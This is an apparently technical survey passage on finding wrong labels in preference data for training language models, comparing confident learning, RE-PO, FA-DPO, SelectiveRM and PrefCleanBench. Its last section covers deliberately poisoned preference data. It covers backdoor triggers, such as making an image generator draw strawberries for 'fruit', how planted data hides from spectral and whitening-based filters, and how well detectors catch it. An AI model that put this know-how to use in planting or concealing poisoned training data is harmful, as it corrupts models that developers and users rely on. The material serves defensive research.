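3. For each example, find the classes whose probabilities reach their thresholds, and take the most probable of them as the likely true class. Leave the example out of the count if no class qualifies.
4. Count the examples for each combination of given label and likely true class. Scale each row of this matrix to the actual number of examples with that label. The share of examples off the diagonal is the estimated error rate.
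5. Flag the examples counted off the diagonal. Alternatively, use the matrix only to estimate how many errors there are, and flag that many of the labels that the predictions contradict most strongly.

The thresholds correct for a model that is more confident about some classes than others. Suppose the threshold is 0.8 for dogs and 0.6 for foxes. If the model gives a photograph labelled "fox" a 0.9 probability of being a dog, the photograph counts as a mislabelled dog. At 0.7, it counts as neither a dog nor a fox, even though "dog" is still the more likely class.

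Northcutt and colleagues prove that the method can find all the wrong labels and no others, even when the predicted probabilities are somewhat inaccurate. However, their theorem assumes that the ideal probabilities are the same for every example in a class, so it doesn't allow for some examples being harder than others.

They tested detection directly by changing labels in CIFAR-10. The table shows results for the version that flags every example off the diagonal, with errors spread across all classes. The swamping rates can be calculated from the other figures.

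| Labels changed | Detection rate | Swamping rate | Precision | Test accuracy, ordinary training | Test accuracy, flagged labels removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.86 | 0.11 | 0.67 | 78.4% | 91.1% |
| 40% | 0.91 | 0.17 | 0.78 | 60.2% | 86.7% |

Removing the flagged labels improved the trained model a great deal, even though about a third of them were correct in the 20% case.

### Real errors in ten test sets

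Real mistakes proved harder to find than these artificial ones. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) applied confident learning to ten widely used image, text and audio datasets. Five crowdworkers checked each flagged example, but for the two largest datasets they checked only a random sample of the flagged examples. A label counted as a confirmed error if fewer than three of the five agreed with it.

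On average, the workers confirmed 51% of the flagged examples, and the confirmed errors implied an error rate of at least 3.3%. The share confirmed varied widely, as these five datasets show.

| Dataset | Examples checked | Confirmed as errors | Estimated minimum error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100 | 15% | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 275 | 20% | 0.54% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 5,440 | 54% | 5.8% |
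| IMDB (film reviews) | 1,310 | 55% | 2.9% |
| AudioSet (sounds) | 307 | 90% | 1.35% |

Precision was lowest on two of the cleanest datasets, as expected when there are few errors to find. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) also found a mismatch on CIFAR-10 between the errors confident learning flagged and those people recognised.

To estimate how many errors the method had missed, experts reviewed 934 flagged and 1,000 unflagged ImageNet images. They judged 41% of the flagged labels and 16% of the unflagged ones to be wrong. Because the method had flagged only 11% of all the images, most of the errors were among the unflagged ones. Northcutt and colleagues put the true error rate closer to 20% than to 6%. The same figures imply that the method caught only about 24% of the errors, compared with 86% or more of the artificial errors in CIFAR-10. Many of the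 missed errors were images that showed two classes. The method caught about 40% of the errors for which the experts preferred the model's suggested label.

Some errors may also be hard to find because a model learns to repeat them. Of 34 networks, NASNet was the best at predicting the original labels of the mislabelled ImageNet images but ranked 29th on the corrected labels. ResNet-18, a much smaller network, went from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger networks may learn the annotators' systematic mistakes. But they found these images by looking for labels that ResNet-50 contradicted, and kept those where people agreed with the label ResNet-50 predicted instead. This favours networks that resemble ResNet-50, which rose from 20th to second, so the comparison may exaggerate the effect of size.

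### From classes to comparisons

A preference pair has two classes, "first answer better" and "second answer better", and swapping the answers swaps the classes. If the order is random, both classes have the same threshold $t$, the average out-of-sample probability of the observed labels. Confident learning then flags a pair when the rejected answer's probability of being better is at least $t$ and above one half. When $t$ is above one half, this is a single cut-off on the margin:

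$$g_i \le -\log\frac{t}{1-t}$$

The count matrix likewise reduces to a single number, the overall flip rate, so the method loses its main advantage over simpler screens. Its cut-off still adapts to the model, which is useful. In the margin-of-3 dataset with 20% flips, where the test on Pearson residuals flags nothing, confident learning sets $t$ at 0.65. This puts the cut-off at −0.61, so it flags every contradicted label.

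It does much worse when some pairs are close, because the clear pairs raise the threshold for all of them. The table compares that dataset with two in which half the pairs have a true margin of 3 and the other half 0.5. Its figures are calculated as if the out-of-sample probabilities exactly matched the observed shares of labels.

| Dataset | Flips on clear pairs | Flips on close pairs | Detection rate | Precision | Estimated flip rate |
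|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs clear | 20% | none exist | 95% | 83% | 23% |
| Half close, even errors | 20% | 20% | 48% | 83% | 23% |
| Half close, uneven errors | 5% | 35% | 12% | 51% | 9% |

In each of the three datasets, one label in five is wrong. In the second and third, no label on a close pair reaches the threshold, so the method misses every flip on those pairs. The third dataset is probably the most realistic, since people make more mistakes when two answers are similar. Its estimated flip rate is less than half the true rate, even though the model's probabilities are as good as they can be.

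### RE-PO: how reliable is the annotator?

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, estimate the reliability of each annotator along with the language model. If an annotator's labels are correct with probability $\eta$, and the model gives the observed label a probability $p_i=\sigma(g_i)$, then the probability that this label is correct is

$$w_i=\frac{p_i\,\eta}{p_i\,\eta+(1-p_i)(1-\eta)}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \log\frac{w_i}{1-w_i}=g_i+\log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$$

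RE-PO repeats two steps. It first calculates $w_i$ for each label. It then trains the language model on a mixture of the label, with weight $w_i$, and its reverse, with weight $1-w_i$, and moves each annotator's $\eta$ towards the average $w_i$ of that person's labels. The likelihood is the same as RW-DPO's, except that all of an annotator's labels share one reliability. RE-PO therefore doesn't need a penalty to keep it from giving a low $w_i$ to every label that differs from the model's prediction.

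The main experiments start with $\eta=0.9$, which adds 2.2 to the margin in the formula. At that value, a label is more likely wrong than right only if its margin is below −2.2, which is equivalent to a Pearson residual above 3.

In one of Cao and colleagues' examples, the prompt asked for the topic of a text as a number from 1 to 14 and nothing else. Both answers correctly gave 13, for film, but broke the rule by adding an explanation. The preferred answer then invented and solved further problems, some incorrectly. RE-PO gave this label a $w_i$ of about 0.037. If $\eta$ was still 0.9, the margin was about −5.5, and the model's probability for the observed preference was only 0.4%. The label looks wrong, but Cao and colleagues chose the example to illustrate the method, so it doesn't show how often labels with such low values are wrong.

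They also prove that RE-PO recovers each annotator's true reliability if the model already predicts the true preferences perfectly. Without that assumption, the data may not determine the reliability. In the margin-of-3 dataset with 20% flips, a reliability of 0.8 with a margin of 3 fits the labels exactly, but so does a reliability of 0.9 with a margin of 1.65. In the second case, RE-PO would assign even a contradicted label a $w_i$ of 0.63, so every label would be rated more likely right than wrong.

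Cao and colleagues tested RE-PO's reliability estimates by adding errors to copies of UltraFeedback, using GPT-4o's labels as the truth. With one or two simulated annotators, the estimates closely followed the true reliabilities. This shows that RE-PO can recognise an unreliable annotator, but they did not report how many of the wrong labels it found.

The other tests measured only the trained model. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges the answers, a 7-billion-parameter model had a length-adjusted win rate of 35.5% when trained with RE-PO and 28.5% when trained with DPO. RE-PO's win rate fell to about 31% when the starting reliability was 0.75 or 0.99 instead of 0.9.

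RE-PO also improved models trained on MultiPref, which identifies its 227 annotators. Most had estimated reliabilities close to 1, but some were much lower. A low estimate doesn't necessarily mean careless work, given the disagreements between experts and crowdworkers in that dataset.

### Predicting flips from the pair itself

FA-DPO, the method in *When Human Preferences Flip*, uses the same likelihood but lets the flip probability depend on the pair. A logistic regression predicts this probability from the two answers' lengths, log-probabilities and DPO rewards, using the average and absolute difference of each.

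These features stay the same when the two answers swap places, so a label and its reverse have the same predicted flip probability. The regression can learn that annotators make more mistakes on long answers. But a bias towards short answers flips labels only when the better answer is longer, and the regression can't represent this directly because the absolute difference in length doesn't record which answer is longer.

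FA-DPO relies on early learning. It first trains the language model briefly, uses that model to fit the flip regression, and then alternates between training the model and fitting the regression. With 20% of the labels flipped on Golden HH, final accuracy was 97 to 99% with this warm-up and 77 to 85% without it.

The experiments used another logistic model to give each label a flip probability, and flipped every label whose probability was above 0.8. With 40% of UltraFeedback's labels flipped, an 8-billion-parameter model predicted 78.9% of the clean test labels correctly when trained with FA-DPO and 65.0% when trained with DPO. This is impressive because nearly all the labels on some kinds of pairs were wrong, and a model trained with a redescending loss would learn those wrong labels. FA-DPO can succeed on such pairs if the language model has learned the right preference from other pairs.

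The test also favoured FA-DPO, because the flips followed a rule of the same form as the one it fits. To make the task harder, the experimenters let FA-DPO use only the length features.

The paper comes close to measuring detection. The predicted and actual flip probabilities had a correlation of 0.935, and the predictions for flipped and unflipped pairs were clearly separated. But it reports no detection rate or swamping rate, and its main results are about the trained model.

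### Leaving some labels unmatched

A wrong label may also differ from the labels of similar answers. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, use this idea in SelectiveRM, a method for reward models that learn from ratings of single answers instead of comparisons. Optimal transport is a way to match two sets of points at the lowest total cost. Here it matches the observed labels with the model's predictions, as follows:

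1. Turn each prompt and answer into a vector with a language model that stays fixed throughout training.
2. For every label $i$ and prediction $j$, add the squared distance between their vectors to the loss from comparing the label with the prediction. A match is cheap if the answers are similar and the label agrees with the prediction.
3. Find the cheapest way to match a share $\kappa$ of the total, leaving the rest unmatched.
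4. Train the reward model on the matched labels and predictions, then repeat from step 2 with its new predictions.

Like least trimmed squares, SelectiveRM keeps a fixed share of the data and ignores the part that fits worst. Pan and colleagues set this share, $\kappa$, to 1 minus the error rate estimated by Cleanlab, which implements confident learning. Those estimates ranged from 1.4% to 47.8% across five public datasets. If Cleanlab underestimates the error rate, SelectiveRM will keep some wrong labels.

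Pan and colleagues converted the ratings in three datasets to high or low and flipped 20% of the training labels. SelectiveRM had a lower mean squared error on clean test labels than ordinary training and 15 other methods for noisy labels. On HelpSteer, the error was 0.063, compared with 0.083 for ordinary training. Language models trained with SelectiveRM's rewards also gave somewhat safer answers. The matching identifies which labels the method leaves out, but Pan and colleagues did not report how many of those had been flipped.

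Comparing similar answers contributed little to the result. Without the distance between vectors, the error on HelpSteer rose only from 0.063 to 0.065, so most of the improvement came from leaving out labels that the predictions contradicted. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the method may fail, as RW-DPO and Hölder-DPO do, if an attacker makes wrong labels follow a consistent pattern.

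## Thirteen ways of cleaning preference data compared

Most of the methods above judge labels with a model trained on those same labels, so consistent errors can go undetected. A developer can instead use models trained on other data. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) tests both approaches in PrefCleanBench, a benchmark that compares 13 cleaning methods on four public datasets.

| Dataset | Training pairs | Who labelled them |
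|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 160,800 | Crowdworkers |
| UltraFeedback | 54,825 | GPT-4 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 72,996 | People and language models together |
| HelpSteer2 | 8,677 | Crowdworkers |

After cleaning a dataset, Yeh and Li trained Llama-3-8B to imitate the preferred answers and then applied DPO to the pairs. They trained another copy in the same way on the original data. Two measures compare the results:

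- The average reward is the mean score that a separate reward model, URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B, gives to a trained model's answers.
- The win-tie rate is the share of 200 test prompts on which GPT-4o rates the answer at least as highly as one from the model trained on uncleaned data.

Of the thirteen methods, two use GPT-4o as a judge, six use reward models, and five rely on rules of thumb about data quality. One of these five keeps the 6,000 prompts with the most topic tags and ignores the labels. Most of the thirteen methods come in two versions, one that removes suspect pairs and one that flips their labels.

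### Eight models trained on the suspect labels

Yeh and Li train eight models on the suspect dataset with different random seeds, average their margins (also called reward gaps) for each pair, and treat the 10, 20, 30 or 40% of pairs with the lowest averages as mislabeled.

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) introduced this method, using ten reward models trained on HH-RLHF. The average gap was negative for about 25% of pairs. GPT-4 agreed with 16.4% of the 500 labels with the lowest gaps, 54.4% of those near zero and 95.6% of those with the highest gaps. Training a reward model on the fifth of pairs with the lowest gaps harmed its performance, and training on the next fifth left its accuracy at about chance.

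Ranking the pairs by margin also avoids one kind of masking. Random flips shrink every margin, so a fixed cut-off can miss the flipped labels, but ranking still selects the fifth of pairs with the lowest margins. In the margin-of-3 dataset with 20% flips, most of the labels in that fifth would be flips.

Averaging several models removes some of the randomness of training, but it can't remove errors that all the models learned from the same labels. In the example of verse and prose, all eight models would give verse a bonus and contradict the one correct label. If the errors of any two models have a correlation of $\rho$, averaging $K$ models is worth only

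$$\frac{K}{1+(K-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.9, eight models are worth about 1.1. Cross-validation wouldn't remove these shared errors either.

### Six models from outside

Committee voting comes from *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024). It uses reward models trained elsewhere, on the reasoning that they are less likely to have overfitted the errors in the dataset being tested. When eight such models voted on HH-RLHF, 7.1% of the labels matched none of their votes, and another 18.7% matched only one to three.

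Three people then reviewed 40 pairs from each level of agreement, and could call both answers good or both bad. The less the committee agreed with a label, the more often the reviewers preferred the rejected answer. Yeh and colleagues examined pairs where the whole committee and most reviewers opposed the label, and attributed 64% of these to clear mistakes. In one, a user liked the idea of board games for a date and asked for other activities. The answer labelled as preferred suggested board games again, while the rejected one suggested dancing, hiking and cooking. In another 18%, both answers were harmful, false or irrelevant. The remaining 18% were matters of taste or differing standards.

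PrefCleanBench uses a committee of six public reward models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The unanimous rule flags a label if all six models contradict it, and the majority rule flags it if at least four do. The table compares the average rewards for the reward gap and the majority vote.

| Dataset | No cleaning | Reward gap, removed | Reward gap, flipped | Majority vote, removed | Majority vote, flipped |
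|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 6.001 | 6.333 | 5.248 | 7.287 | 7.010 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.109 | 3.889 | 4.114 | 4.253 | 4.028 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.318 | 6.482 | 6.125 | 8.478 | 3.179 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.509 | 6.534 | 5.207 | 6.834 | 5.458 |

Removing the pairs that the majority voted against gave the highest average reward of all 13 methods on every dataset. Reward-gap removal raised the average reward only slightly on three datasets and lowered it on UltraFeedback. Yeh and Li repeated the scoring with two other reward models. With both, majority-vote removal again scored higher than reward-gap removal on all four datasets, and reward-gap removal scored lower than no cleaning on every dataset except HH-RLHF.

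The difference was smaller with GPT-4o as the judge. On HH-RLHF, the win-tie rates were 70.5% for majority-vote removal and 68.0% for reward-gap removal. On UltraFeedback, reward-gap removal was ahead, 68.0% to 65.0%. With only 200 prompts, each rate has a margin of error of about 7 points.

The comparison doesn't show how much of the committee's advantage comes from its independence. Its members were also chosen for their high scores on RewardBench, and four of the six have 27 billion parameters or more. A stronger judge would probably find more errors even if it had trained on some of the same data. The committee also may not be fully independent. Yeh and colleagues say that reward models of this kind typically train on datasets such as UltraFeedback, one of the four datasets being cleaned. The committee improved the average reward least on UltraFeedback.

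### Why removal usually beats flipping

For five of its ways of choosing suspect labels, PrefCleanBench tests both removing the pairs and flipping their labels. Removal gave the higher average reward in 16 of 20 comparisons across the four datasets. The largest difference was on PKU-SafeRLHF, where flipping the labels that the majority opposed lowered the reward from 6.318 to 3.179, while removing the same pairs raised it to 8.478.

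Flipping a correct label does roughly twice as much damage as deleting it. Deletion removes one piece of evidence for the better answer, while flipping also adds a piece of evidence for the worse one. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because flipping a wrong label also helps twice as much as deleting it.

More importantly, flipping every label that a judge contradicts replaces the annotators' choices with the judge's, so the share of wrong labels becomes the judge's error rate, however good the annotators were. Removing the contradicted pairs leaves only those on which the annotator and the judge agree, so a wrong label survives only if both made the same mistake. The table shows the results if 20% of the labels are wrong and the judge's mistakes are independent of the annotators'.

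| Judge's accuracy | Pairs left after removal | Wrong labels after removal | Wrong labels after flipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 62% | 9.7% | 30% |
| 80% | 68% | 5.9% | 20% |
| 90% | 74% | 2.7% | 10% |

If a judge is right 80% of the time, flipping the labels it contradicts leaves the error rate unchanged here, but removing them cuts it by more than two-thirds. Removal has no benefit if the judge is wrong on exactly the same 20% of pairs as the annotators, because it then contradicts none of their labels.

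Some pairs also have no right label to restore. Yeh and Li looked at 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the majority vote flagged and 50 that it kept. Many of the flagged pairs had poor prompts, such as a simple greeting, a vague question, or a request for product descriptions with no product data. The answers were generic or made up, so reversing the preference between them fixed nothing. Some of the flagged labels were correct. More generally, *CleanRM* (2026) notes that a response that breaks an explicit instruction is clearly worse, but people can reasonably differ over whether practical help is better than empathy.

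The training procedure makes a wrong flip more harmful. The model first learns to imitate the preferred answers, so a wrong flip trains it to imitate the worse answer before DPO begins.

Flipping did help in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, perhaps because so many of the labels with the lowest gaps were wrong. PrefCleanBench flips 10 to 40% of each dataset. If only about a quarter of HH-RLHF pairs have a negative gap, flipping 30 or 40% reverses some labels that match the models' rankings.

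### A language model as the only judge

The judge methods use GPT-4o to score both answers from 1 to 10 and flag the label if the rejected answer scores higher. Checking HH-RLHF this way costs about $350. Removing the flagged pairs raised the average reward on three datasets but lowered it on HelpSteer2, from 6.509 to 5.657. Flipping their labels instead lowered it on all four.

Yeh and Li examined 100 HH-RLHF pairs on which GPT-4o and the committee disagreed, and found that the two answers in a pair were usually of similar quality. They argue that the committee does better because, when both answers are harmful, GPT-4o has to guess and keeps about half of the pairs, whereas a committee splits its votes and is more likely to remove them. But if six models guess independently, at least four oppose the label only 34% of the time, so the majority rule would remove fewer of these pairs than a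 single guessing judge, which removes about half. The committee's advantage must come from something else, such as better judgement on pairs where one answer is clearly better.

Language-model judges also disagree with people often. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026), a judge's labels matched the original human labels on 68.1% of comparisons from Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena). Removing every label the judge contradicted would delete nearly a third of the data. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another only slightly more often, so many of the deleted labels could reflect ordinary differences of opinion.

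A stricter rule is to act only when several judges agree that a label is wrong. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) used this rule to prepare reference sets of 256 and 512 pairs, flipping a label only if three different language models all judged it wrong. Suppose each judge is right 80% of the time and 20% of the labels are wrong. If the judges' errors are independent, all three will oppose 51% of the wrong labels and 0.8% of the correct ones, so 94% of the flips will be right. If they all make the same mistakes, only 50% of the flips will be right, even though the vote for each flip is still unanimous.

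### How much to remove

The reward-gap method needs the analyst to choose how many pairs to remove. Yeh and Li tried four settings, with these average rewards:

| Dataset | None removed | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 6.001 | 6.143 | 5.931 | 6.333 | 6.057 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.109 | 3.992 | 3.889 | 3.842 | 3.731 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.318 | 5.998 | 6.482 | 5.884 | 5.870 |
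| HelpSteer2 | 6.509 | 5.657 | 6.534 | 6.401 | 6.544 |

They conclude that the best share of pairs to remove is between 20 and 30%, but the results don't support any single figure. Only 6 of the 16 settings beat no cleaning, and on UltraFeedback, removing more pairs always made the result worse. The main comparison also used a favourable setting for each dataset, which a developer would have to find by training and evaluating several models.

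The results for HelpSteer2 are particularly erratic. Removing the lowest 10% of pairs lowered the reward by 0.85 points, but removing the lowest 20% raised it above its original level. Differences between training runs may explain this better than the quality of the labels, but Yeh and Li don't report repeated runs. If chance alone can move the reward this much, the reward gap's best improvement, 0.33 points, is weak evidence that the method helps. The majority vote's improvements of 1.29 on HH-RLHF and 2.16 on PKU-SafeRLHF are more convincing than its improvements of 0.14 and 0.33 on the other two datasets.

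Another odd result is that the unanimous rule lowered the reward on PKU-SafeRLHF to 3.273, even though it removes only labels that all six models contradict, which should be the safest deletions. The majority rule removes all the same pairs and more, and it gave the best result. The two additional reward models also scored the unanimous rule's model well below the one trained on uncleaned data, so the evaluator probably didn't cause the drop. The number of wrong labels left in the data doesn't easily explain this result.

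### Other algorithms and models

Yeh and Li tested majority-vote removal with seven other training algorithms. It raised the average reward in 26 of 28 cases, but with the CPO algorithm, the reward on HelpSteer2 fell from 6.920 to 4.305. Removal helped on all four datasets even with robust DPO, which already corrects for random flips, because that correction can't repair bad prompts or consistent biases and so left bad data to remove.

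Majority-vote removal gave less consistent results with four other language models, which had 1 to 7 billion parameters. It improved the average reward in all eight tests on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF but in only three of eight on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2, so it may not help on a new dataset. Yeh and Li did not include the reward-gap method in these tests, so they compared it with voting using only one language model and one algorithm.

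### Better models without better labels

PrefCleanBench scores cleaning methods by the performance of the model trained on the cleaned data, not by how accurately they flag wrong labels. Yeh and Li acknowledge that they can't measure recall or the false positive rate because they don't know which labels are wrong. Their results show that a method can produce a good model without detecting wrong labels. Keeping only the 6,000 HH-RLHF prompts with the most tags discards 96% of the pairs without checking any labels, yet it gave a higher average reward (6.720) than reward-gap removal did.

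In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) improved models while deliberately keeping some of the most suspicious labels. They ranked HH-RLHF pairs by the absolute size of the reward gap, so their filter removed near-ties and kept pairs with large gaps, even when the gap contradicted the label. They also tried random subsets, a control that PrefCleanBench lacks. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to the dataset's chosen answers, at each method's best subset size.

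| Model | All pairs | Random subset | Largest absolute gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% |
| Llama-2 7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% |

For Mistral, deleting pairs at random produced over 40% of the improvement. Any cleaning method should therefore beat random deletion of the same number of pairs before it is credited with finding errors.

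Another problem with the win-tie rate is that it counts ties in favour of the cleaned data. If two equally good models tie on a quarter of the prompts, each has a win-tie rate of 62.5%. On UltraFeedback, all 13 methods had win-tie rates of at least 58%, but only three raised the average reward.

The average reward may be biased towards the committee. If its members and the final evaluator all tend to score long or neatly formatted answers highly, the committee will keep pairs that favour such answers, and the evaluator will give high scores to a model trained on them. Yeh and Li used a separate reward model for the final scores, but it could still have the same bias. One of the two additional evaluators, QRM-Llama3.1-8B, is a smaller model related to a committee member. GPT-4o is a somewhat more independent check, and Yeh and Li report that its judgements agreed well with people's on 50 HH-RLHF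 prompts.

Yeh and Li suggest measuring detection directly, with a benchmark in which people have verified some of the labels. Flipping known labels takes less work. Pan and colleagues did this, treating the original labels as correct because they had estimated that their datasets contained little noise. But errors that mask one another also produce a low noise estimate, and a method that finds such errors would then be scored as wrong for flagging them.

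## Labels poisoned on purpose

To test a detector, researchers usually flip known labels at random or by a simple rule. An attacker instead chooses which labels to corrupt, and these errors can all push the model in the same direction. When they do, a screen based on margins misses them, as in the earlier example of an attacker who favours long answers.

### What an attacker can change

A threat model states what an attacker wants, what they can change and how much of it. In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026), the attacker can reverse up to $K$ labels in a preference dataset, where $K$ is the attacker's budget, but can't add pairs or edit answers. The attack succeeds if a model trained on the altered dataset with DPO behaves almost like a target model the attacker chose.

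Other attackers add new pairs. Yang and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis by Nika and colleagues, who found that the number of added pairs needed to mislead training grows in proportion to the size of the original dataset. Attackers can also alter the answers and let honest annotators label them, so that no label is wrong.

An attack meant only to make a model worse shows up in the model's test scores. A backdoor is much harder to detect from those scores, because the model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger the attacker chose. Most of what researchers know about screening data for backdoors comes from studies of image classifiers.

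### Spectral signatures

In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) planted 250 images in one class of CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class. Networks trained on this data put close to 90% of test images containing the trigger into the attacker's chosen class. Their accuracy on ordinary images stayed at 92 to 93%, the same as for a network trained on clean data.

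The filter that Tran and colleagues proposed ignores the network's predictions. It uses the network's internal representation of each image, the list of numbers that one of its late layers computes:

1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. Collect the representations of all images with the same label, and subtract their mean.
3. Find the direction in which these representations vary most.
4. Score each image by its squared distance from the mean along that direction.
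5. Remove the images with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the attacker could have planted, and train a new network on the rest.

Planted images can form a group of their own within a class, because the network has learned to respond to the trigger. Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of the images is planted, the centres of the two groups are a distance $\Delta$ apart, and neither group has a variance above $\sigma^2$ in any direction. Tran and colleagues prove that the filter separates the groups almost completely if

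$$\Delta^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

For the filter to find the planted images, the groups must be about 11 standard deviations apart when there are 250 planted images among 5,250, and about 16 apart when there are 125. A larger group of planted images is easier to find here, the reverse of what happened with the Hawkins–Bradu–Kass data, because the filter uses variance to find them and each additional planted image adds variance along the line between the two centres.

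In eight settings with 250 planted images, one round of removal left between 0 and 57 of them. With 500 planted images, it left between 0 and 7. With 57 left, the trigger worked on only 2.0% of test images after retraining, compared with 1.2% for a network trained without the planted images.

The filter achieves this by deleting many good images. When the assumed limit is 250, it removes 375 images from each of the ten classes, because nobody knows which class the attacker chose. At most 250 of the 3,750 deleted images can be planted, so the filter's precision is at most 6.7%. The deletions did little harm to the classifier, which still had thousands of images per class.

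### How the poison hides in the covariance

The variance $\sigma^2$ in the condition above is the largest variance in any direction, even if the planted images differ from the rest in another direction. Clean images of deer vary a lot for reasons unrelated to any attack, so the filter may measure that natural variation instead of the difference between planted and clean images.

For example, suppose clean representations have a variance of 100 along direction A and 1 along direction B. An attacker plants 2.5% of the images, all shifted by 10 along B. This shift is ten standard deviations, but it raises the overall variance along B only to 3.4. The filter therefore checks direction A, where the planted images look like all the others.

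The usual remedy is whitening, which rescales the data so that every direction has the same variance. The result depends on which data supply the variances:

| Rescaled with | Variance along A | Variance along B | Direction that stands out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 3.4 | A |
| Covariance of all the data | 1 | 1 | neither |
| Covariance of the clean data | 1 | 3.4 | B |

Whitening with the covariance of all the data fails because the planted images inflate the variance along B, and dividing by that variance removes the signal they produced. The z-scores of the two flips in the first worked example shrank for the same reason. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) gives a theoretical version of this failure. After whitening with a non-robust covariance, all directions have the same variance, so a filter that looks for the strongest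 one picks at random. In high dimensions, a random direction carries almost no information about the poison, so removing the extreme points along it doesn't lower the poisoned share.

### SPECTRE

The defender needs the covariance of the clean images without knowing which images are clean. Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *SPECTRE*, estimate it with robust statistics. Their estimator has the same purpose as the minimum covariance determinant, but it works by repeatedly discarding the points that make the data look least like a normal distribution. The whole method has four steps:

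1. Reduce the representations from 4,096 dimensions to at most about 100. The theory behind the estimator requires a number of images that grows with the square of the dimension, and each class has only about 5,000.
2. Estimate the mean and covariance of the clean images robustly.
3. Whiten all the images with these estimates.
4. Score the images, remove those with the highest scores, and retrain.

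The score in the last step is a compromise between an image's overall distance from the centre and its distance along the single strongest direction. Each measure fails on some attacks when used alone. In one test with 500 planted images, removing images by their distance along the strongest direction left 118 of the planted images in the data, while using the compromise score left none.

The next table shows results for a simple attack on one class. Hayase and colleagues also ran their method with the ordinary covariance in place of the robust one, which isolates the effect of robust estimation.

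| Planted images | Removed by spectral signatures | Removed with ordinary covariance | Removed with robust covariance | Trigger success, no defence | After spectral signatures | After SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 471 | 471 | 500 | 94% | 0.4% | 0% |
| 250 | 103 | 203 | 249 | 89% | 88% | 0.1% |
| 125 | 0 | 51 | 124 | 63% | 83% | 0% |

With 125 planted images, spectral signatures removed 187 clean images and no planted ones, and the trigger then worked more often than with no defence. Whitening with the robust covariance detected all but one of the planted images. Whitening with the ordinary covariance still detected 51, perhaps because some planted images remained far from the centre overall.

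Spectral signatures did much worse here with 250 planted images than in Tran and colleagues' own tests, so the results depend on the classes involved. SPECTRE's results also vary by class. Hayase and colleagues tried a more varied attack on nine other pairs of classes, and SPECTRE removed between 0 and 122 of the 125 planted images. When the attack used images of dogs to target the cat class, SPECTRE removed one, and the trigger's success rate rose from 53% to 67%. Hayase and colleagues suspect that the network had already merged the planted and clean images before the layer that the filter uses.

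Attackers can also design their data to evade such screens. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) found SPECTRE unreliable against its attack on some datasets.

### From images to preference pairs

These filters compare each image with others that have the same label. Preference pairs have no such classes, so a filter would naturally examine the feature difference $z$ between the chosen and rejected answers instead. Flipping a label reverses the sign of $z$ but leaves $zz^\top$ unchanged, so it affects the covariance only by moving the mean.

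A spectral filter on fixed features would therefore be better at finding planted pairs with unusual content than at finding flipped labels on existing pairs. It might do better with features that the model learned from the poisoned labels, since the attack can change those features. Spectral signatures worked on images because they used learned features; Tran and colleagues found no usable signal in the raw pixels.

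In *The Alignment Illusion*, Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested six detectors on poisoned preference pairs for image generators, but not spectral signatures or SPECTRE. They argue that those two methods assume poisoned examples are mislabelled, whereas the labels in their attack are correct. This reason for leaving them out isn't convincing, because Hayase and colleagues had also tested attacks with correctly labelled images, and SPECTRE removed every planted image whenever the attack succeeded more than 10% of the time.

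### Six detectors on poisoned image preferences

In Duan and colleagues' main tests, the attacker contributes image pairs to a crowdsourced dataset but doesn't control their labels. These pairs make up 2% of the dataset. The attacker wants the generator to add a chosen concept whenever a prompt contains a trigger phrase, for example to draw strawberries whenever someone asks for fruit. Stable Diffusion 3.5 drew strawberries for 6.3% of such prompts before the attack and for 96.9% after training on the poisoned pairs with DPO. Standard measures of quality on ordinary prompts changed by less than 1%, except for one that improved slightly.

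Asking people to check the labels would not have helped. In a blind test with 120 poisoned pairs, a majority of three annotators confirmed the intended label for 91.7% and saw something wrong with 0.8%.

Some of Duan and colleagues' detectors use the representation of the chosen image, others use the difference between the two images' representations, and the rest use scores from a reward model. Isolation Forest, one of the methods, measures how quickly random splits of the data separate a point from the others. The last two columns show the share of poisoned pairs caught when the threshold allows a swamping rate of 1% or 5%.

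| What the detector examines | Method | AUC | Caught at 1% | Caught at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen image | Mahalanobis distance | 0.808 | 6.4% | 23.8% |
| Chosen image | Isolation Forest | 0.417 | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| Difference between images | Mahalanobis distance | 0.529 | 1.1% | 5.3% |
| Difference between images | Isolation Forest | 0.389 | 0.0% | 1.1% |
| Reward of the chosen image | z-score | 0.657 | 3.0% | 8.6% |
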